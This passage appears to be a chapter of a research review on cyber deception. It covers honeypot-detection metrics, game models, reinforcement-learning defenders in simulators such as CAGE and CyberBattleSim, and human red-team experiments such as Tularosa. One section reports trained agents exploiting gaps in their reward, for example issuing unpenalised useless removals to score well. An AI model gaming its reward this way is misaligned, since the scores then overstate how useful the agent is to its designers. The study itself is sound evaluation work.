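Pawlick and Zhu describe a test that shows where the two rates come from. Defenders often run honeypots on virtual machines, which take longer than physical ones to carry out certain instructions. An attacker can time these instructions and flag any host that takes longer than a set limit. The times vary, and those for virtual and physical machines overlap, so a lower limit catches more honeypots but also flags more real machines.

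Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a probe distinguishes decoys from real hosts. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. In the example, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.12. A value of zero means the probe flags real hosts as often as decoys, so it is useless. After the defender disguises the real hosts, d′ falls to 0.59.

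Bias measures where the player or probe sets the limit. A common formula is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. The original probe has a bias of 0.22, so it leans slightly towards not flagging. After the disguise, its bias is −0.55 because it now flags most hosts of both kinds.

Two probes with the same sensitivity can have different values to an attacker. A probe that flags 95% of decoys and 32% of real hosts also has a d′ of about 2.12. But it makes the attacker pass up so many real hosts that it is worth only 2.3 points after the deduction for using it, less than attacking without it. Since attacking a real host gains twice as many points as attacking a decoy loses, an attacker in this game should lean towards treating doubtful hosts as real. Players who show this bias are not necessarily gullible.

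A detector's bias can also affect the opponent's behaviour. Pawlick and colleagues (2018) find that detectors designed for a high hit rate lead to more honest signalling than those designed for few false alarms. In their numerical results, the receiver does best when the detector makes both kinds of error equally often.

To score people in this way, the game has to record whether the player thinks each host is real or a decoy. The player's choice to attack or leave a host doesn't show this reliably, because it also depends on the points. Each player needs to judge a fair number of real hosts and decoys. With only five decoys, one different answer moves the hit rate by 20 percentage points, and a rate of 0% or 100% makes d′ infinite. Researchers usually adjust such extreme rates slightly before calculating d′. The formula assumes that the evidence for both kinds of host follows bell curves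 of equal width, which a designer should check if possible.

### Why the share of decoys matters

What a player can conclude from a flag depends on sensitivity, bias and the base rate, which is how common decoys are.

If 500 of 1,000 hosts are decoys, the original probe flags 400 decoys and 50 real hosts, so a flagged host is a decoy with probability 400/450, or 0.89. If only 50 are decoys, the probe flags 40 decoys and 95 real hosts, and the probability falls to 40/135, or 0.30. The probe's error rates are the same in both cases, but most of its warnings are wrong in the second. The attacker should then ignore them, since attacking a flagged host is worth about 5.6 points on average.

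Designers often make half the hosts decoys, as in the six-server game and HackIT, to give players equal practice with decoys and real hosts. But a player who learns to trust warnings in such a game could trust them too much in a network where decoys are rare. Similarly, a defender who practises on alerts that are real attacks half the time could trust alerts too much in a job where nearly all of them are harmless.

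A designer can test whether players account for the base rate of decoys by running the game at two rates, such as 5% and 50%, and telling players the rate each time. Players who respond to a flag the same way at both rates are probably ignoring the base rate. The same result is harder to interpret if players are not told the rate and have no chance to learn it.

### Four outcomes to record

An attack on a decoy doesn't prove that the deception fooled the attacker. In the example with disguised hosts, an attacker who attacks a flagged host believes it is probably a decoy, but attacks anyway because the odds are still good enough.

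In another chapter of *Cyber Warfare*, Heckman and Stech distinguish what the target of a deception believes from what the target then does. A player can recognise a deception and still do what the deceiver wants.

A game should therefore record four things separately:

- whether the player met the deception, for example by scanning a decoy or opening a planted file
- whether the player believed it
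- whether the player acted on it
- whether the player lost by it

Two decoys can produce the same final scores but need different fixes. Suppose 100 attackers play against each decoy, and 20 of them lose points by attacking it. Only 25 attackers find the first decoy, and 20 of them attack it, so it is convincing but in the wrong place. Ninety find the second, but 70 of them leave it alone, perhaps because it looks fake or worthless.

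Belief is the hardest of the four to record. The designer can ask players how likely they think it is that a host is a decoy, and give more points for answers closer to the truth. But asking this warns players that decoys exist. One solution is to ask only some players and compare their behaviour with that of the rest. Another is to ask everyone at the end, although by then players know how their attacks turned out and may misremember what they thought. The log also provides indirect evidence, since an attacker who ran several checks on a host before attacking it was presumably suspicious.

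Loss also needs a careful definition. A player who leaves a real host because it looks fake has lost a chance to score 10 points, even though the resulting score of zero looks neutral. A player who spends 20 minutes on a decoy before recognising it and leaving has lost time that the score may not count. The safest measure is the difference between players who face the deception and similar players in a control condition without it.

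A defender who only wants to create ambiguity is trying to make attackers unsure and slow, so the share of players who believe a decoy is real would be a misleading measure of success. Better measures would be the time attackers spend and the number of hosts they leave alone.

### Are real players this rational?

The main objection to these models is that they assume players know the probabilities, calculate correctly and expect their opponents to do the same. An intruder in a real network may not know q or how accurate its tools are.

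Li and Zhu (2024), in *Symbiotic Game and Foundation Models for Cyber Deception Operations*, find equilibrium models less useful for tactical decisions, such as how to respond to an attack in progress, than for long-term ones, such as how much to invest in security, where a rough answer is good enough. Defenders struggle to establish what an attacker knows and can do. The game itself may change when someone publishes a new vulnerability, and the two sides may meet too few times to settle into an equilibrium. Representing unknowns as probabilities helps only partly, because someone has to estimate the probabilities, often from very little data.

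An experiment avoids some of these problems because the designer can tell players the value of q and the accuracy of the probe, let them practise and hold the rules constant. The equilibrium then serves as a benchmark rather than a forecast. If players keep buying a probe that they know is worthless, comparing their choices with the equilibrium helps to identify the mistake, even though the model didn't predict it.

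A more serious criticism is that the assumption of rationality leaves out much of what people mean by deception. Kiekintveld and colleagues argue that in a model with perfectly rational players, the recommended strategy can be to hide information by randomising, but not to create false beliefs, because a rational player reasons correctly from the evidence. But Pawlick and colleagues write in their survey that the sender in some signalling equilibria can cause a specific false belief. The two claims are probably compatible. In the example with the original probe, an attacker correctly believes that an unflagged host is real with probability 82%. About one time in five the host is a decoy and the attacker is mistaken about it, but the attacker's beliefs are right on average. A rational player can't keep overestimating how often unflagged hosts are real, but people might, and a defender could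 exploit that.

Level-k models, one family of behavioural models, try to describe such players by assuming that people reason a limited number of steps ahead. In the example, a defender who hasn't thought about probes leaves real hosts undisguised. An attacker one step ahead buys the probe and trusts it. A defender another step ahead disguises the real hosts, and an attacker one step beyond that stops buying the probe. The attacker who trusts the probe earns 3.0 points against the first defender but only 0.5 against the second, so thinking one step ahead helps only if the opponent has thought less. Trencsenyi and colleagues object that these models represent differences in how far people reason but offer little insight into what causes them.

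In *Cyber Warfare*, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez propose studying cyber conflict with another kind of model, in which players judge their options by the results they remember. Such a player might leave a host after hitting two decoys in a row, even though the odds haven't changed. People may also care about more than points. Pawlick and colleagues' survey cites experiments in which people passed up a gain more often when getting it required a lie than when it required a simple choice. A human defender might therefore plant fewer decoys than would earn the best score, and a designer could mistake this reluctance for a lack of skill.

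Behavioural models can be too flexible. A common type, the quantal response model, assumes that players choose the better option more often, but not always. At q = 0.5, where attacking is worth 2.5 points, it can predict that 62% of players attack or that 92% do, depending on how strongly it assumes that players respond to points. Researchers normally set this strength to match their data, so a good match in one condition is weak evidence for the model. A fairer test is to fit the strength to one condition and use it to predict another. If 62% of players attack at q = 0.5, the simplest version of the model predicts that about 40% will attack at q = 0.8. A model of perfectly rational players predicts 100% at q = 0.5 and 0% at q = 0.8.

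## Building a simulated network and training agents in it

The games in the previous section are small enough to solve on paper, but in a network of a dozen machines the two sides usually have too many possible sequences of moves. Researchers instead simulate the network in software, have agents play on it thousands of times, and study what the agents learn.

### Turning a network into a game

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which trains the older, trial-and-error kind of agent, not a language model. The designer has to define five things for such an agent. CAGE Challenge 2, a public contest to defend a small simulated company network, is a typical case, which Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describe:

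- **State:** what is true of the network at that moment, such as which of its 13 machines the attacker controls.
- **Observation:** what a player can see of the state. The defender receives 52 bits, four for each machine.
- **Actions:** the available moves. The defender can wait, analyse a machine, set up a decoy service on it, remove an intruder who has ordinary user access, or restore the machine to a clean copy, which removes any intruder but disrupts work.
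- **Reward:** the points after each step. The defender loses points for every machine the attacker fully controls, depending on the machine's value, and for every restoration.
- **End of the episode:** an episode is one play of the game, and here it lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps.

Deception depends on the difference between state and observation. The state records that a service is fake, but the attacker's observation doesn't.

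Q-learning, one of the simplest learning methods, keeps a table that estimates the total future reward for each action in each state. After each action, the program moves the estimate for that action part of the way towards r + γ × (the best estimate in the new state), where r is the reward it just received and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can handle more states than a table could list.

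### Simulation and emulation

A simulation uses a rule to decide at once whether an attack succeeds. An emulation runs the attack as real code against real software on virtual machines, so logins take time, attacks can fail halfway, and rebooting a machine disconnects whoever is using it.

This realism makes training slower. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) trained a defender on an emulated network of eight machines with real web servers, databases and honeypots. The defender acted every five seconds, so a 100-step episode took about eight minutes. Even with eight copies of the network running for three days, it could play at most about 4,100 episodes, whereas a simulator can run a million.

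A simulation is therefore better for comparing many types, numbers and placements of decoys. An emulation is necessary when a claim depends on details that a simulator leaves out, such as response times that might let an attacker recognise a honeypot.

### Decoys in CyberBattleSim

Microsoft released the simulator CyberBattleSim in 2021. It represents a network as a graph whose points, or nodes, are machines, files and accounts. *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification* (2025) points out that such a simulator reacts to the attacker's actions, which a fixed dataset can't. The original version had no deception. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* added it to a small example network with nine real nodes.

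The attacker starts out controlling one client computer. It can attack from a node it controls, attack a node it can see, or connect to a node with a stolen password. The first two actions reveal passwords and more nodes, but only the third gives the attacker control of a new node. The most valuable node comes last on the route, so the attacker has to take over the whole network to get it.

The researchers added decoys, which look like copies of real nodes but which the attacker can never take over. Passwords on real nodes lead to these decoys, but the attacker's connection fails. The researchers also added honeypots, which the attacker can take over but which contain only fake passwords (honeytokens) and links to dummy machines.

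Taking over a real node earned the attacker 1,000 points, and winning earned 5,000. The attacker lost 100 points for the first connection to a decoy or honeypot, 10 for using a fake password, and 1 for repeating either mistake.

The researchers tested four attackers. One used Q-learning with a table, and another used deep Q-learning. The third followed a rule of trying any unused password first, and the fourth chose at random among the valid actions. Each had 250 episodes of up to 5,000 steps. The researchers varied the number of fakes, starting with copies of the nodes nearest the entry point, and the percentages below appear to be averages across the different numbers of fakes.

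| Attacker | Wins against decoys | Wins against honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | 65% | 27% |
| Deep Q-learning | 59% | 19% |
| Random | 59% | 19% |
| Unused passwords first | 0% | 0% |

Honeypots stopped more attacks than decoys did and wasted a larger share of the attacker's actions. Fakes near the entry point worked better than fakes near the target. The best position for a single decoy depended on the attacker. A copy of the third or sixth node on the route hindered the table learner and the password attacker, while a copy of the first also hindered the deep learner.

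The researchers call these results a sanity check with no unexpected findings, and note that some of the differences are within the variation between runs. The random attacker's row is probably the most informative. Rewards and penalties don't affect its choices, yet it won far less often against honeypots, probably because they are full of fake passwords and dead ends that use up its 5,000 steps. The deep learner's results were almost the same, so wasted steps may explain most of the effect on it too. The password attacker's zero is evidence for deception only if that attacker can win on a network without fakes.

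### How the reward can fix the finding

No defender was active in these games, so an attacker that set off an alert could carry on. The 100-point penalty stood in for a real defender's response, and such a penalty can determine the result.

Suppose an attacker loses 1 point per step and has two routes to its target. The direct route passes a host that is a decoy with probability 0.3. The other route has no decoys but takes 10 more steps. If the penalty for touching a decoy is L points, the attacker loses an average of 0.3 × L points to the decoy on the direct route, or 10 extra points on the detour. A well-trained attacker therefore takes the detour only if L is more than 10 / 0.3, or about 33.3 points.

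With a penalty of 100, the expected loss on the direct route is 30 points and the attacker avoids the host. Reducing the penalty to 10 lowers the expected loss to 3 points, and the attacker no longer avoids the host, even though the network and the decoy are the same. A researcher who tried only the larger penalty might report that decoys deter attackers, when the result depends on the penalty they chose.

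One remedy is to train attackers at several penalties and report where their behaviour changes. A better one is to replace the penalty with a consequence inside the game. Suppose touching the decoy alerts a defender, who throws the attacker out with probability d, and the attacker would otherwise earn 1,000 points at the target. An attacker on the direct route then loses 0.3 × d × 1,000 points on average, so it should take the detour if d is above about 3.3%. A researcher could estimate d, unlike a penalty of 33.3 points, by watching how a real security team responds to alerts.

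The discount factor can determine a finding in the same way. The example assumes that the attacker gives later points full weight. The CyberBattleSim study lists γ = 0.015 for its table learner, and if γ has its usual meaning, a penalty of 100 points one step later counts as 1.5 points now. Such an attacker can hardly plan a detour around a decoy several steps ahead, so its failure to avoid one is weak evidence about whether decoys deter attackers.

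### The CAGE Challenges

The CAGE Challenges are contests in which a learning defender faces scripted attackers in a simulator called CybORG. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that entries compete for the highest reward.

In CAGE 2, the defender plays against one attacker that already knows part of the network's layout and another that must search for its route. The defender can add decoy services to real machines during the game. Claypoole and colleagues replayed the first- and third-place entries, from the teams Cardiffuni and Mindrake. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the attacks that would have given the attacker immediate full control of a machine, but often more of the attacks that gave only ordinary access then succeeded.

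The comparison of attacks with and without decoys isn't controlled. It partly compares two areas of the network, because Mindrake always had decoys on the machines that attackers tried to break into in one area and usually had none in the other. The scripted attackers also tend to repeat an attack that has just failed, which makes a decoy more effective than it would be against an attacker that learns. Mindrake, which relied mainly on decoys, scored slightly worse than Cardiffuni, which mostly analysed machines and removed intruders.

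Later entries have improved on these scores. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) reports that its defender, which keeps a running set of guesses about the hidden state, outperformed Cardiffuni's.

CAGE 4 is more realistic. A team of defenders protects several networks with random numbers of machines and services. Actions take different lengths of time, and simulated users cause false alarms. The attacker can check whether a service is a decoy, and a defender can block the attacker's address after the attacker contacts a decoy.

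The scores are still hard to interpret. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran the two defenders that researchers usually compare new ones with, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The defenders averaged about −191 and −131, close to their published scores. But 41% of KEEP's loss came from a one-point penalty for each restoration, which the reward tables in the challenge's instructions don't list. In a matched comparison, H-MARL Expert scored 51 points higher, and about 40 of those points came from ordering fewer restorations.

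If a defender is still busy with its last action, the simulator ignores any new order to it, but still deducts points if the order was for a restoration. KEEP normally checks whether the defender is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, KEEP lost another 100 points per episode, almost all from penalties for restorations that never happened.

Chance also affects scores. The official script fixes the random numbers that generate the network but not those behind the defender's choices. As a result, the scores of two identical copies of KEEP can differ by up to 14.9 points after 100 episodes each, while only 4.65 points separate the top two entries on the leaderboard. Scores vary even more between training runs. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times, using a repaired version of its training code, the average scores ranged from about −317 to −190. Before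 claiming that one training method is better than another, a designer should therefore train agents with each method several times.

### The test of CCAT

The Cyberspace Course of Action Tool (CCAT), a commercial product from the American company SoarTech, trains both an attacker and a defender. In tests at the Naval Postgraduate School, the attacker tried to steal a file of personal data and corrupt a system file on a simulated office network. *Testing Deception with a Commercial Tool Simulating Cyberspace* (Drew and Heinen, 2022) describes training in rounds, each with a new attacker that plays a million games against earlier defenders and a new defender that plays a million against earlier attackers. After training, SoarTech's engineers selected the attacker and defender closest to an equilibrium and ran 100 test games between them.

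*Evaluating a Planning Product for Active Cyberdefense and Cyberdeception* (Green, Drew and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments. Under Drew and Heinen's scoring rule, the attacker earns points for reaching its goals and loses points for its actions. The defender loses the points the attacker earns and also loses points for its own actions. A score closer to zero is better for either side.

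| Experiment | Defender's score | Attacker's score | Attacker's steps to corrupt the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No deception | −3,850 | −1,534 | 32.6 |
| 2. Two decoy servers and two decoy files as bait | −1,427 | −1,861 | 33.5 |
| 3. Real files renamed as camouflage | −4,158 | −1,658 | 32.8 |
| 4. Decoys and camouflage | −1,475 | −1,803 | 32.9 |
| 5. No deception, newer software | −3,944 | −1,551 | 25.7 |
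| 6. Defender delays the attacker | −3,636 | −1,682 | 26.0 |
| 7. Attacker floods part of the network as a distraction | −3,310 | −1,740 | 29.3 |
| 8. Attacker fakes a trusted address | −3,908 | −1,668 | 25.2 |

Decoys improved the defender's score by about 2,400 points, while camouflage alone made it slightly worse. Green and colleagues conclude that deception is cost-effective. But the decoys added only about one step to the average attack, so much of the gain may have come from attacks that they stopped altogether. In the later experiments, the average counts only games in which the attacker reached its goals. If the earlier average was calculated the same way, it leaves out failed attacks. Green and colleagues give no completion rates for the earlier experiments, so it is hard to tell how many attacks the decoys stopped. The gain could also come largely from the point values that the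 designers chose. Drew and Heinen say these were "based on estimates and heuristics" and that similar results in the real world are not guaranteed.

Experiments 5 to 8 are weaker evidence. In 7 and 8, the attacker is the one who deceives. Drew and Heinen also report that two of their scenarios, which match experiments 6 and 7, added 10 and 100 machines to the network. Green and colleagues omit this. The attacker reached its goals in 73% of games in experiment 7, compared with 88% in the control, and Drew and Heinen say the extra machines made the attack take more effort. The new version of the software alone shortened the attack by about seven steps, which is more than any deception lengthened it, so the researchers were right to run a second control.

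SoarTech trained the agents and ran the games for experiments 5 to 8, and one of the 2023 paper's authors works there. An independent team could check the main result fairly easily by repeating experiments 1 and 2 with several newly trained pairs of agents and different points for the decoys.

### Learning the reward from human experts

*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* proposes inferring attackers' rewards from records of the professional red teamers in the Tularosa study, so that designers wouldn't have to guess them. The technique, inverse reinforcement learning, finds the reward that would best explain the observed behaviour.

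Researchers first divide the records into states and actions. A state might include the machines an attacker has found and the alerts so far, and an action might be a scan or a break-in. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, and that experts choose roughly as in the quantal response model. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded behaviour as likely as possible. In the simplest case, where only the next action matters, experts are about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action whose reward is one unit higher than another's. If they pass over a certain kind of host 2.7 times as often as they attack it, researchers infer that the reward for attacking it is one unit lower than for passing it over.

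The inferred reward could then train a simulated attacker, which in turn could train a defender. The proposal doesn't include a trained system, so nobody has shown that this works better than guessing. Deception also makes the reward harder to infer, because a red teamer who attacks a decoy believing it is real may seem to like decoys, unless the state records that belief. The Tularosa data include some self-reported beliefs, which might help.

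A language model can also propose the rewards, as in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), which covers aggressive attackers, stealthy attackers, and defenders that place decoys. This makes it easier to try many rewards, but the rewards are still guesses until someone compares them with real attackers.

### How training fails

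Agents can learn to recognise a decoy by a feature that exists only in the simulator. In a fixed network of nine nodes, a Q-learner can memorise that attacking a certain node loses it 100 points without learning anything about decoys in general. A designer can spot this if the attacker avoids decoys before examining them but can no longer do so when the decoys are moved or renamed. To fix it, the designer can shuffle names and positions in every episode and test on layouts the attacker never saw in training.

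Some designers avoid the problem by making decoys identical to real hosts, as in the work on language models and rewards. But then the attacker can't practise counter-deception at all, and real honeypots do have distinguishing features. Du and Kiekintveld cite research showing that attackers can identify simpler honeypots by the way they implement network protocols. Their own attackers check whether a service's greeting looks right, whether a password they found works, and whether a captured machine contains what it should. A simulator could include similar checks, with error rates measured on real honeypots.

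An agent that trains against one opponent may learn only that opponent's habits. A large drop in score against a different opponent is a sign of this. Rice and colleagues changed the CAGE 4 attacker so that it broke in faster and did more damage, and both defenders' losses rose about sixfold. Some of that increase must come from the attacker being more dangerous. To find out how much, a designer could train a new defender against the changed attacker and see how much better it does than the original two.

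Du and Kiekintveld's results show that the value of decoys depends heavily on the attacker. Their cautious scripted attacker withdraws from a host at the first suspicious sign, while their bold one often carries on. A simple defender that plants decoys and isolates any machine where one is triggered scored 197 points better than no defence against the bold attacker, but only 40 points better against the cautious one. The remedy is to train against a varied group of opponents, as CCAT does, and keep some opponents back for the final test.

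Agents also exploit gaps in the reward. In CAGE 2, there is no penalty for trying to remove an intruder, even when there is none. About 56% of Cardiffuni's actions were removals, but only 0.26% of its actions were removals from a machine where the attacker had ordinary access, which is where removal works. On a real network, constantly shutting down programs on healthy machines would annoy users. Decoys carry no penalty in CAGE 2 either, although real ones take effort to run. A designer can detect this kind of exploit by counting how many actions change anything, and by tracking a result that isn't part of the reward, such as how much work users lose. The designer can then penalize every action that would be a burden in practice, and vary the penalties to see whether the same strategy still wins.

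Finally, agents that learn a skill in a simulator can fail to reproduce it on a real network. Du and Kiekintveld cite the original CybORG report, in which agents trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulator. Designers can detect this problem only by running the same agent in both the simulator and the emulator. They can reduce it by making simulated actions slow and unreliable, or by measuring delays and failure rates in an emulation and building them into the simulator.

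Researchers can also train agents in the emulation itself, as Du and Kiekintveld did. Their defender learns to predict how the network will respond and practises mostly on its own predictions, which makes up for the small number of real episodes. After three days it lost 48 points per episode against the cautious attacker, compared with 102 for the better of two standard methods. Part of that lead may come from extra information, since during training it also learned from a record of the attacker's actions. The users and attackers were still scripts, so this defender has not faced a person trying to work out which machines are fake.

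## Testing human attackers against decoys

A person attacking a network, unlike a script, can get bored, lose confidence or suspect a trap where there isn't one. To find out how decoys affect people, researchers have to recruit participants to attack a network.

### Running the experiment

In most of these studies, researchers recruit players, assign them at random to conditions and brief them. The players then attack identical copies of a network for a fixed time while software logs their actions, and the researchers debrief them afterward.

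A mistake at any step can create a difference between groups that is unrelated to the decoys. If players choose their own sessions and the experienced ones prefer mornings, a study that uses decoys only in the afternoon will make decoys look better than they are. Random assignment prevents this. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes similar precautions for the later steps. The same proctors read the instructions from a script, everyone had the same tools, and players couldn't discuss the task during breaks. The researchers also left out the flags used in capture-the-flag contests, partly because a flag might have given away the deception.

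Keystrokes and network traffic show what players did but not what they believed, so players in the Tularosa study posted their plans and findings in a chat channel as they worked. Some wrote much more than others. Observers in smaller pilot studies had asked players to think aloud. This gave more detail but was impractical with up to ten people working separately in one room.

### Consent and debriefing

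Research participants normally learn what will happen to them before they agree to take part. But a player who knows that half the machines are fake can't serve in an uninformed condition. Researchers therefore usually tell players the truth about the risks, recording and time involved, and say that the briefing leaves out some details. After the experiment, they explain the deception and let players withdraw their data.

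In the Tularosa study, professional red teamers carried out the attack as contract work. They learned before travelling to the site that they would attack a simulated network to test defensive software and that researchers would monitor them. The personality questionnaires, cognitive tests and heart-rate wristbands were part of a separate, voluntary study that offered a $25 gift card. Six people declined and wrote a longer report instead, so refusing didn't let them leave early. The researchers promised not to give individual results to employers, which should have reduced the pressure to perform. But people whose companies had signed the contract may not have felt entirely free to refuse the attack work.

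A player who learns about the decoys in a debriefing can warn later players. The Tularosa players had to sign an agreement not to reveal the task or the defences to anyone, including other participants. A designer can also postpone the full explanation until the last session is over. Either way, players who have been debriefed can't take part in a later test that requires them not to know about the decoys.

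### Cohen's 30 runs

In 2001, the computer security researcher Fred Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of deception on five teams of students, aged 16 to 38. Each team was scheduled to attack a network in six four-hour exercises, for a total of 30 runs. At first, one team always faced deception, one never did, and the others were randomly assigned to face it or not. An observer recorded each team's progress on a map of steps, some leading towards the real target and others towards fakes.

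In the first exercise, the deceived teams attacked a network with two identical systems, a fake one that was easy to find and a real one that was harder to find. They broke into the fake one, believed they had won and stopped. In the third exercise, the researchers flooded the network with false information. The deceived teams found both real and fake systems but couldn't tell them apart, and got no further.

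The researchers then explained everything, including how the deception software worked, and gave the teams three sessions against one new network. Deceived teams still made slower progress than the others. Two of the three deceived teams gave up before the end, so three of the 30 runs did not take place.

Those two teams are hard to score. The deception succeeded if the defender's goal is to make attackers leave, but the students said they preferred to spend the time on other activities, which a determined intruder might not. Their departure also distorts the later averages, because only three of the 15 people who started this stage facing deception were still playing in the last session. A designer should decide before the first session how to score players who quit, for example as attackers who never reached the target.

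The 30 runs are weaker evidence than 30 independent runs would be, because the same five groups of students supplied nearly all of them. The observer also knew whether deception was switched on, sat in the room with the players and sometimes laughed. But the method already had the main parts of later studies: a control condition, identical copies of the network, and players with different amounts of knowledge about the deception.

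### The Tularosa study

The Tularosa study tested far more people, with 139 professional red teamers across 17 sessions. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed 123 of them after excluding a session with data problems, another that started late, and one person who didn't meet the selection criteria.

The study had a 2×2 design, which varies two factors independently and so produces four conditions. The network either contained decoys or didn't, and the instructions either mentioned deception or didn't. The warning was a single sentence: "There may be deception on the network." (One passage in the 2021 paper says that players with decoys received it, but this conflicts with the paper's own list of conditions.)

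Every player attacked a copy of an office network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. In the decoy conditions, the researchers added 50 decoys, again half Windows and half Linux. The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attack on them failed. A failed attack alone didn't expose a decoy, because attacks on real machines also fail for many reasons.

Players took the role of a spying group that had already got into the network. They had one day to collect as much useful information as they could without endangering later operations. Without flags, the researchers had no single measure of success, so they recorded many things, including which machines players attacked, which files they copied and what they reported.

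The table shows some results for each condition. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, and the designers had left several real machines open to it. The last row comes from *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020), a doctoral dissertation on the same data.

| Measure | No decoys, no warning | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |
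|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| EternalBlue attempts on real machines, average per player | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| EternalBlue success messages on screen, total | 235 | 95 | 93 | 107 |
| EternalBlue failure messages on screen, total | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |
| Successful attacks that players reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts in standard detection software, average | 550 | 734 | 973 | 1,138 |

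Decoys drew effort away from the real machines. Players who faced decoys targeted about 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for players who didn't, and sent real machines about a quarter less data. Six players who faced decoys copied valuable files, compared with 13 who didn't, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The players also seem to have been poor at avoiding decoys. In the decoy conditions, 52% of the commands that named a specific machine named a fake one. Half the machines were fake, so players who couldn't tell real from fake would have named fake ones about as often.

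Ferguson-Walter and colleagues emphasise that decoys had the greatest effect when combined with a warning, which contradicts the common assumption that a defender should keep decoys secret. Warned players aimed a widely used attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for unwarned players. They also touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes instead of 21, apparently because they went looking for the deception. One wrote afterwards, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

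Other measures suggest that the warning helped players. Of the 30 warned players, 11 tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 unwarned ones. The warned players may have recognised the decoys and left them alone. Ferguson-Walter considers this explanation but prefers to count the difference as slower progress, partly because warned players misidentified more machines. On that reading, both more and less contact with decoys can count in favour of the warning. Writing down in advance what each result would mean, as Sandia's researchers did for their deterrence game, would have made this evidence stronger.

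Unwarned players who faced decoys produced nearly three times as many failure messages as any other group. The researchers think these players kept repeating attacks that could never work, because they blamed themselves or their tools. But the difference was not statistically significant, and a few very persistent people could account for much of it.

### When there is only a warning

In theory, a warning can slow an attacker even on a network with no decoys. In the earlier probe example, the attacker earns 10 points for attacking a real host and can spend 1 point on a probe that flags 10% of real hosts by mistake. On a network with no decoys, an attacker who isn't worried about them attacks every host and averages 10 points per host. An attacker who believes that half the hosts are decoys probes each host, skips the ones flagged and averages 8. If the network is full of odd-looking machines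 and the probe flags 30% of them, the average falls to 6.

In one of the pilot studies, red teamers heard that deception might be present on a network that had none. They became suspicious of a real machine because its user's surname had no vowels, its address had changed since their earlier notes, and a scan had returned the word "unknown". According to Ferguson-Walter, the team kept investigating the machine to prove it was fake, although their task was to steal data. Two of Cohen's teams made similar mistakes after learning about deception, but recovered fairly quickly.

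The Tularosa results are less convincing. Players who received only the warning reported fewer successful attacks than the control group, but tried EternalBlue on real machines about as often. The two warned groups took an average of 175 minutes to target their first real machine with the attack tool, compared with 129 for the unwarned groups. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.072), and half of the warned players also faced actual decoys, which may have slowed them down. Ferguson-Walter concludes that the study doesn't make a strong case for the warning alone.

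She suggests that the simulated network was too tidy. It had no real users and few unexplained faults, so a suspicious player had little to misread. The warning may also have been too weak. At the end of the day, players said whether they thought deception was present, and researchers scored their answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The average was 3.2 with the warning and 2.6 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Decoys raised the average from 2.2 to 3.6. To test the warning properly, a designer could use a copy of a messy working network and tell players what kind of deception to expect. A more specific warning about decoys had slowed the pilot players' first moves.

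Ferguson-Walter also looked in the players' written reports for signs of familiar reasoning errors. The most common sign among players with decoys was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The control group showed the fewest signs of bias overall, and players with both decoys and a warning showed the most. These results are only suggestive, because the reports often mention deception and the people coding them could have worked out which condition a player was in. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, is nevertheless interested in provoking such errors in intruders and runs a programme on attackers' cognitive biases called ReSCIND.

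### How many players a study needs

Suppose a designer expects 60% of attackers to steal a file without decoys and 40% to steal it with them. The usual standards are a 5% chance of a false alarm if decoys make no difference, and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of players per group is then

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)²,

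which is about 97. In this formula, 1.96 comes from the 5% standard, 0.84 from the 80% standard, and 0.5 is the average of the two success rates.

A study with 130 players in two groups of 65 can reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more. The Tularosa analysis had 60 players with decoys and 63 without, so its limit was about the same. Comparing two of the four conditions, such as 30 players with decoys and a warning against 35 with neither, raises the limit to roughly 34 points. The Tularosa study could therefore easily have missed a moderate effect of the warning alone.

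About 21% of players without decoys copied valuable files, compared with 10% of players with them. If those are the true rates, a study would need about 180 players in each group to detect the difference reliably.

The researchers usually put everyone in a session into the same condition, so that players wouldn't give anything away to people in another one. This may have further reduced the effective size of the study, because people in the same session might share an employer or have the same technical problems, so they are not fully independent. With about eight players per session and one condition in each, even a correlation of 0.05 between players in the same session would reduce the effective sample size from 123 to about 90.

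The number of measures is also a concern. If a study tests 40 independent measures and decoys affect none of them, about two will still be significant at the 5% level. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues tested many measures and left out the non-significant comparisons to save space, so readers can't tell how many there were. Some of the statistics also look wrong. For the use of a stolen administrator account, the paper gives a p-value of 0.0034, but the test statistic implies about 0.034.

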